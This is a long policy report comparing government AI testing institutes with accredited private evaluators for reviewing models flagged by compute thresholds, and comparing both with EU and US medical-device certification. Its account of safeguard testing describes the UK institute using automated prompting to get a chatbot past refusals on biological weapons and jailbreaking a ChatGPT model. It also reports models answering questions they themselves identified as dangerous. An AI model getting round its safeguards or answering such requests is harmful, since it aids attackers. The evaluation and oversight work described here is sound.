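# Who reviews AI models flagged by compute thresholds: government testers or accredited private evaluators

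## What a compute threshold leaves undecided, and who can finish the review

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in long runs on thousands of specialised chips. Since 2023, governments have used the size of those runs to decide which models need legal attention. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations above which a law applies to a model or its developer. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), the EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. The usual American figure is 10^26, which appeared in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, and later in state law.

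Crossing the compute threshold flags a model, but it does not show whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or whether its developer has taken sensible precautions. A closer examination, called second-stage review, has to settle those questions. A public body can do this review with its own staff or rely on private examiners whom the state has recognised as competent.

### What the number measures

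A model consists of billions of numerical values called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how badly it predicts, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Readers often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, and more in practice because real runs fall well short of full speed.

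Training compute appeals to regulators because the figure is available early and costs little to produce. A developer can estimate it before training begins from the planned architecture and the amount of data, and already does so for its own budget. The company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model. Compute also rises with spending. On Heim and Koessler's fairly optimistic assumption about rental prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts small firms and university laboratories.

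Training compute is linked to danger in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Lower error tends to bring greater ability. Greater ability makes the model more useful to people who want to misuse it and gives everyone else more reason to depend on it. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, accept that each link is loose and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

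### Two models on either side of the line

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, and OpenAI's o1 illustrate how crude a compute threshold is. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek reported scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 seem to have taken quite different amounts of computation to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates R1's total in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, using details that DeepSeek published. Pre-training, the long first run over general text, took roughly six operations for each of 37 billion active parameters and each of 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems, added about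 6 × 10^23. If a later round, which DeepSeek described less fully, used as much again, the total would still be under 5 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. OpenAI has not published a number for o1. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* places it above the threshold because it probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had the hardware, but marks this judgement as speculative. On these estimates, the threshold would flag o1 but not R1.

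Part of the gap comes from algorithmic efficiency. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 was built, yet performs markedly worse. Epoch AI's explanation is that Llama lacked V3's architectural improvements. Another part comes from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which has the same architecture, with about a fifth more compute. OpenAI's models show the same effect. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at coding and search, because of new methods applied after pre-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold for the same performance.

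Training compute doesn't measure a model's safeguards. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ completely in whether they refuse a request for help with an attack, and in how easily a user can get round the refusal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit inside the standards agency NIST, has compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged in both security and performance, so the near-tie with o1 on benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported probably overstates DeepSeek's performance.

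### A filter, and what slips under it

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. They argue that a crude, easily applied measure should trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and assessing the risks. More burdensome, definitive duties should wait for a measure closer to the actual danger, above all tests of what the model can do. They would allow some precautions at the threshold if the developer can drop them when they prove unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological study.

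*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of thresholds, as finding the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler answer that she overlooks the limited purpose of thresholds. Their answer seems right for models that are flagged needlessly, since second-stage review can clear them. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody reviews them.

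DeepSeek's more recent V4-Pro is close to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens, which by the formula above comes to about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP before any reinforcement learning. If the later stages took the same share of compute as they did for R1, the total would exceed 10^25, so the model's legal status depends on which stages count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute, but that advice is now out of date. The AI Act's recitals instead include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. CAISI evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, which makes it roughly level with the best models of summer 2025 and so probably ahead of many models above the EU threshold.

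Developers can also stay below a compute threshold in other ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using far more computation at inference, when the model is run. The paper finds that no existing threshold regime addresses inference, though it still regards thresholds as a useful pre-screen.

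Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Where developers publish too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores, and on models with known compute these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, putting the model above the EU threshold when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator therefore needs records from the developer or its chip supplier.

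Official bodies acknowledge that compute thresholds have limits. The European Commission considers training compute the most suitable measure at present but an imperfect proxy, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary, *EU AI Act Obligations on General-Purpose AI Model Providers*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that officials be able to change the metric as well as the threshold number.

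### The three tasks of second-stage review

Crossing a compute threshold leaves open what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough. A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will look for and the protections it will apply if it finds them.

Model testing is the most technical of the three. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI examined capabilities, security and safeguards, and compared the model with earlier American and Chinese ones. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, as DeepSeek does, an evaluator can download the model and start testing. For a closed model, the evaluator depends on the access the developer grants, and an ordinary customer's access is a poor basis for a verdict. Heim and Koessler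 want evaluators to fine-tune a model and add other enhancements to draw out its full abilities, because a test may miss a capability if the tester doesn't try hard enough to elicit it. Testing safeguards means attacking them, ideally with some knowledge of how they work. This work requires machine-learning engineers, specialists in fields such as biology or computer security who can recognise a dangerous answer, and a large computing budget.

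A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) defines it as an assessment by an independent external party, and reports that Anthropic and the technology group G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The evidence is mostly inside the company, in test logs, minutes of release decisions, security records and the recollections of staff. Reviewers need skills close to those of a financial auditor, who samples records and notices what is missing, and enough technical knowledge to tell whether a summary of test results matches the results.

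The same paper distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which is whether a framework, and the way the company carries it out, would reduce the risks enough. A company whose framework contains no commitments on cyberattacks could pass a compliance review while releasing a model that is very good at them. An adequacy review requires the same access as the other two tasks, and also the developer's reasoning, such as why it set a danger level where it did and which attackers it had in mind. The reviewer must know about threats, some of which only governments see, and it helps to have read the frameworks of rival companies. Reviewers also have few standards to measure against. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, lists the lack of standards among the main objections to compulsory evaluation. How much risk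 the public should bear is also partly a political choice, which makes adequacy the hardest of the three tasks to hand to a private firm.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose combining much of this in one audit of the whole company. They object to judging models in isolation because harm can come from weak information security or from a model that the company uses internally and never releases. They grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence the result deserves. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides; at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. They consider the lowest level the best that current practice achieves, and the top two not yet feasible. Because developers keep changing models and the software around them, an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so a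 single review before release is not enough.

### Who could do the work

One option is in-house testing, in which a public body employs the testers. Another is to use accredited private evaluators and auditors, whom a public or authorised body has recognised as competent and independent. The strongest form of accreditation is a licence, without which nobody may do the work. The two options can also be combined. Agency staff might test models for the most sensitive dangers while accredited auditors review compliance, or private evaluators might do all the work while the agency repeats a sample of it.

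Private review usually comes with a payment rule commonly called auditee-pays, under which the firm under review chooses its examiner and pays the bill. An examiner who wants next year's contract has a reason to read doubtful evidence kindly, and a firm can sound out several examiners and hire the most lenient. Strict examiners then lose business, so standards may fall across the market even if no one lies. One submission cited by NTIA predicts that market incentives will "tilt towards incentivizing lax audits". Reputation pushes against this, since a clean report from a notoriously soft examiner is worth little to an insurer or a customer, but reputations suffer only when failures come to light. Brundage and colleagues want examiners to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Many of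 them work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, so their worry about the payment model is more convincing and their preference for private auditors slightly less so.

Businesses more often complain about cost. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an AI audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a small company. That is about one per cent or less of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations, though a deep audit of a leading developer would surely cost more than the Chamber's estimate.

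A government agency that reviews models itself avoids the conflict of interest but faces a shortage of specialists, because AI companies want to hire the same people and public salaries seldom match theirs. The caseload is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity or agility.

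Governments have made the same choice before, for medical devices, company accounts and factory pollution, and those arrangements have a record. Four questions put them on the same footing as the newer ones for AI:

1. Who accredits the evaluator or auditor, and can that body withdraw its recognition?
2. Who pays, and does the payer also choose?
3. Who checks the checker, whether by inspecting its files or by repeating part of its work?
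4. Are there enough competent people to do the reviews that the law requires?

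## Testing by government staff: the UK and US AI institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government AI institute whose specialists test advanced models, often before release. Several other countries, including Japan, Canada, India and Australia, have formed similar institutes. The British and American institutes work directly with the leading developers, so their record is the best available evidence on testing by government staff.

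### What the institutes can require

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

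The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, and over 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. The New York Times put the total workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, so the exact number is uncertain. The institute recruits through public advertisements, such as *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), and hires from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. The maximum salary below senior leadership is £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages in industry for what some of them call a "tour of duty".

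CAISI is much smaller. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the old name. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). That would pay about 50 people at the top British rate, with nothing left for computing or offices. The secretary of commerce made CAISI the main government contact for companies that want their models tested, and could presumably reassign that role.

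Both institutes get access to unreleased models because developers agree to provide it. CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). By May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do without first getting past its refusals.

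The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second channel on 2 June. Instead of setting a compute threshold, it requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars agencies from reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September.

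On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department separately used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Its letter to the company required a licence before any foreign person could have access to them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Partial compliance would have been hard, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company shut off all access the same day.

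The order was probably based on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, which the company described as minor and common to other models. The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eventually withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump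 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The United States can therefore stop a release, but that power belongs to the export-control authorities, not CAISI. A secret letter is also a poor substitute for second-stage review, because other developers cannot learn from it which test a model must pass. The European Commission, by contrast, has powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act.

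### A British evaluation, step by step

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. Its cyber work that spring and its published methods show how such an evaluation works.

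The AI Security Institute starts by choosing which models to test. In its first year, it wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it looks for systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It named scaling laws as one way to find them, so training compute acts as a filter here too, and acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluators next add software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools and recover from errors. Many of the institute's cyber tasks hide a "flag" in a target computer system, so the evaluators can score an attempt automatically by checking whether the model found it. One exercise in 2026 was a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model's result means little without a human baseline, so the institute estimated that a skilled hacker would usually take 20 hours.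 It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster.

The New York Times reported this result without a success rate, so it is better evidence of the models' speed than of their reliability. One exercise also cannot represent the whole field, because the institute has found that performance varies greatly between kinds of cyber task.

How far the testers go depends on what they find. The institute has described three tiers:

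| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Work by hand to draw out abilities, new attack strategies, some testing by outside or in-house experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. The institute called this an ideal it was working towards, and it did not claim that its methods revealed nearly everything a determined attacker could get from a model. It also tunes its methods on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would exaggerate the result.

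The institute tests safeguards differently, by trying to get past them. Reporters from The New York Times watched four of its experts ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, the team ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the developers, who try to fix the weaknesses and report back.

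The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely. It shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. It does not pass or fail models. In *Early lessons*, it judged the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The institute's second-stage review therefore informs ministers and developers but leaves the release decision to the company.

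### Reasons to keep testers on the public payroll

To judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, a tester needs to know what attackers currently lack. The AI Security Institute points out that detailed work on paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information, which state evaluators are unusually well placed to use. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies join its evaluations. A private evaluator could employ people with security clearances, but it would still depend on the state to share the intelligence.

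In-house testing also removes the commercial tie, since taxpayers fund both institutes. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, looked likely to reach $900 billion. Career ties are harder to remove, because much of the British institute's senior staff comes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people who join for a limited term may well go back to industry.

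The third advantage is that the state keeps what it learns. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, so test results can reach the centre of government directly. The institute has also built Inspect, an open-source system for running evaluations. A private examiner has less reason to share its methods with competitors, and a government that only reads private reports may lose the ability to judge them.

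### Pay, speed, politics and consent

Salaries are the most obvious difficulty. The British institute has hired well despite low pay, but it relies on people who accept a large financial sacrifice, and there are probably too few of them to staff a much larger body. CAISI has had even less to offer. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Six days from announcement to published findings is fast for a regulator. But running all three of the institute's testing tiers in sequence could easily take longer than the 30 days that developers may offer under Executive Order 14409. Testing is most likely to run out of time on models that cause concern in the early tests.

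Political direction has visibly damaged CAISI in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

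Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press reports no case of a changed result, so the critics are describing a risk. But outsiders cannot tell whether findings have changed when a testing body publishes nothing. The British institute also answers to ministers and has only an interim director, but it continues to publish.

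Executive Order 14409 also raises the question of who checks a government tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' fees, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The agencies would keep the final decision. This would take time and money, but it would be close to a backcheck inside the public sector.

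Dependence on developers' consent may be the greatest weakness. Developers can narrow or withdraw the access they give, and an institute that embarrasses them risks losing early access to their next model. This pressure resembles that on an auditor who hopes to keep a client, though no money changes hands. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps in voluntary review: major developers may decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, and the review period may be too short. It also notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

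### A division of labour between public and private testers

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit regimes, eight American and one European, to see when public bodies do the audits themselves. The cases include aviation, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They divided each audit into three stages (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and recorded who was responsible for each.

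They then scored each industry on seven conditions. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly third parties could be harmed, how costly it is to verify a firm's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the required skills, and public attention. Public bodies were more involved where criticality and concentration were high. In aviation, the regulator takes part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body oversees the auditors.

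Stein and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between independence and flexible capacity. Independence matters most where an error could harm many outsiders and is hard to detect, and public bodies or publicly appointed examiners offer more of it. When checks are routine and numerous, flexible capacity matters more, and a private market can supply it. Before choosing an examiner, a government should therefore consider how critical the audit is, then who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it.

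Who should test an AI model depends largely on how much access the test requires. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test examines its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved when a test concerns critical risks such as those to national security, needs grey- or white-box access and exposes sensitive information. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and black-box tests such as standard benchmarks to private firms. The public body would accredit those firms, set quality standards and impose consequences for bad work.

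It is unclear how much of this follows from the nine cases. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all seven conditions, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI received a range of 1.7 to 2.86, which is too wide to place it among the other cases. The recommendation therefore depends on a separate judgement that AI's risks are severe, as Stein and colleagues state explicitly. Events since 2024 support the upper half of their range, at least for cyber capabilities, because commercial models can now carry out a 32-step network attack.

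Another limit is that the study records how audits are organised, not whether they work. It assumes that a regime suited to its industry's conditions will tend to be effective, so a bad arrangement produced by lobbying or historical accident would still count as a guide. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics and history shaped many of these regimes.

Stein and colleagues also seem too relaxed about security audits. They assign most of these to private firms because the methods are mature in other industries, yet they describe AI security audits as sensitive for national security. An auditor who learns how an intruder could steal a model's parameters has information that a hostile state would want. Private firms could do this work with security clearances, as Stein and colleagues suggest for deep model tests, but that would be far from an open market.

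The institutes' record since 2024 supports the technical part of the proposal. CAISI has tested models with their safeguards removed, sometimes in classified settings, which is roughly the work that Stein and colleagues reserve for the state. CAISI's partnership with Scale AI fits the private evaluators' part. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the resulting set of 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions accurately on average. Even when the models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

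The institutes lack the resources and rights that the proposal assumes. Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff for AI audits, but CAISI's budget would barely cover 50 well-paid people. Stein and colleagues also wanted governments to guarantee access to models and facilities. The British institute claims on its website to have privileged access to developers' approaches, but according to The New York Times its researchers receive no information about how companies train and build their top models. In either case, the institute has no legal right to that information.

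The assumption that few models would need deep tests has also become less plausible. Stein and colleagues thought that public bodies might manage these tests because few firms could afford to train the most advanced models. If the number of flagged models grows as forecast, an agency could examine only a fraction of them in depth. It would need another filter after the compute threshold, perhaps black-box tests run by private firms, to decide which models its own staff should examine.

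The American record also shows that government ownership protects a tester from pressure by the company under review but not from political pressure. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as highly independent because they face public scrutiny, and worry mainly about influence from the company. But CAISI now publishes little, which weakens scrutiny, and it may answer to the White House, so politicians who favour the industry could influence it. To resist political pressure, a testing body would need at least a duty to publish and a director whom ministers or presidents cannot easily dismiss.

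Oversight of private auditors has hardly begun, and neither institute can license auditors or punish careless ones. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed making evaluation compulsory rather than voluntary, through a programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The department has long experience of doing secret scientific work, but it would have to compete with CAISI for AI specialists.

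The Congressional Research Service names two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a House bill, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, though its title suggests that its main concern is discrimination. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft when the service reviewed it, would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. In July 2026 the service still presented compulsory testing before release as a question for Congress, so none of these proposals had become law by then.

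Compulsory testing would solve the problem of access and bring in developers who now stay away. It would not solve the staffing problem unless Congress also funded more staff, and Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations. A compulsory scheme would also need a deadline, because an understaffed agency could otherwise keep a harmless model off the market by failing to reach it. If the deadline were short, however, a dangerous model could go on sale before anyone had finished testing it.

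## Medical devices: private notified bodies in Europe, agency reviewers in the United States

The European Union and the United States review the same medical devices differently, so their records can be used to compare private examiners with government staff. To sell a new heart valve in both markets, a company hires a private organisation, called a notified body, to certify it for Europe, and applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own staff decide whether it can be sold in the United States.

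Regulators in Europe and the United States first sort devices into classes by risk, a crude filter much like the compute threshold in AI laws. The classes run from stethoscopes in Class I to pacemakers in Class III, and they determine how closely a device is reviewed. About two-thirds of newly marketed devices in the United States need no formal FDA evaluation, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), a systematic review of research on both systems.

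### How a manufacturer gets a European certificate

A notified body gets its authority from a single EU member state. The national authority checks the applicant's staff, expertise and independence, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, hence the name. It also supervises the body and can withdraw the designation. Most notified bodies are testing and certification companies, such as Germany's TÜV Rheinland.

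The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it under a private contract. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out the procedure that most makers of Class III devices followed under the old directive, which governed the market until 2021. The body first audited the company's quality system, meaning its written procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection. The audit team had to visit the factory and include at least one member who had assessed the same kind of technology before. The body then examined a dossier on the product's design. If both were satisfactory, it issued certificates, and the manufacturer could put the CE mark on the device and sell it anywhere in the EU.

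After issuing a certificate, the notified body had to inspect the manufacturer periodically. It could also visit unannounced, run tests and demand any information it needed. If the device or the factory no longer met the requirements, the body had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the manufacturer corrected the problem.

European governments do not approve individual medical devices. They choose and supervise the private notified bodies that examine them, and a certificate from any of these bodies is valid in all member states. A strict national authority therefore cannot protect its own patients from a lenient body designated elsewhere, and a manufacturer that expects trouble from one body can apply to another.

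The payment arrangement also affects what outsiders can learn. A researcher who asked a notified body for clinical data received an e-mail describing the body as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and the data as commercially sensitive. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, which reprints the reply, notes a general lack of public data in the EU. One e-mail can't show how notified bodies in general see themselves, but the secrecy is well documented. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) wanted to compare the evidence behind European and American approvals but could find no information on the clinical data that notified bodies had used. They used Austrian assessments made before reimbursement decisions instead.

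### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, sold them across Europe and beyond, and hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times, always with notice, but never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

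Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it used the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that the contract between TÜV Rheinland and PIP didn't include her, that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody had reason to suspect the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

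The Court of Justice disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification. It held that a notified body takes part in the procedure to protect the people who end up using the device. But it found that the directive allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices and read business records without imposing a general duty to do so. A notified body still had to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step needed to meet its obligations. National law determined whether an injured patient could claim compensation from a careless body. The requirement to carry liability insurance did not by itself give patients a right to compensation.

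The problem with this ruling is that a notified body that checks very little will rarely find evidence that obliges it to check further. Paperwork from suppliers could have exposed PIP's fraud, but a factory tour on an agreed date probably could not. TÜV Rheinland had the legal power to ask for the paperwork but little commercial reason to, because PIP was paying its fees. Still, its behaviour may not have been unusual. When the European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits, it noted that there was no established practice for them.

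National courts reached different results on liability. The German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Mrs Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the Aix judgment in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. The court of appeal there found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the French authorities exposed the fraud. Many patients pursued the certifier because PIP was insolvent.

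Liability is often suggested as a remedy for the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own examiner, because an examiner who may have to compensate victims has a reason to be strict. The PIP litigation suggests that this threat is weak unless the law specifies what an examiner must check and whom it must compensate. An AI company would probably hire its evaluator under a private contract much like PIP's, and third parties harmed by a model would face the same argument that the contract did not include them.

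### Stricter designation and a long queue

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 to replace the directive, and the new law began to apply in May 2021. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in assessing each candidate for designation as a notified body, so a single lenient government has less influence. Notified bodies must audit each manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The PIP ruling had left unannounced visits to the body's discretion. The manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays it.

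Every existing notified body had to apply again, and many did not return. Around 80 worked under the old rules in the early 2010s. By spring 2023, two years after the regulation took effect, there were 39. The number has since risen to 53, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the Commission that every notified body answered. Of these, 52 can certify ordinary medical devices, and the other covers only laboratory tests and similar diagnostics, which have a separate regulation.

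Those 52 bodies had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates by the end of February 2026. The gap of almost 15,000 somewhat overstates the queue, because the total includes refused and withdrawn applications, and a single application can lead to several certificates. Almost 10,000 of the applications are for changes to certificates that manufacturers already hold.

A manufacturer can expect to wait more than a year for a certificate. Of the notified bodies that had issued one for a quality system, 62% usually took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and 30% took six to 12 months. When the certificate also covered an individual product, as it does for the riskiest devices, 51% took 13 to 18 months and 41% took longer. Getting the contract signed adds up to two months in most cases, and more than six in some.

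*Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association, shows how slowly the system got going. By the end of 2021, Team-NB's members had received 4,666 applications and issued 892 certificates, or about one for every five applications. By the end of 2025, they had received 25,978 applications and issued 13,953 certificates, or more than one for every two. But output may have stopped growing. *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, gives running totals for devices and diagnostics together, which imply about 5,600 new certificates in 2024 and about 5,200 in 2025.

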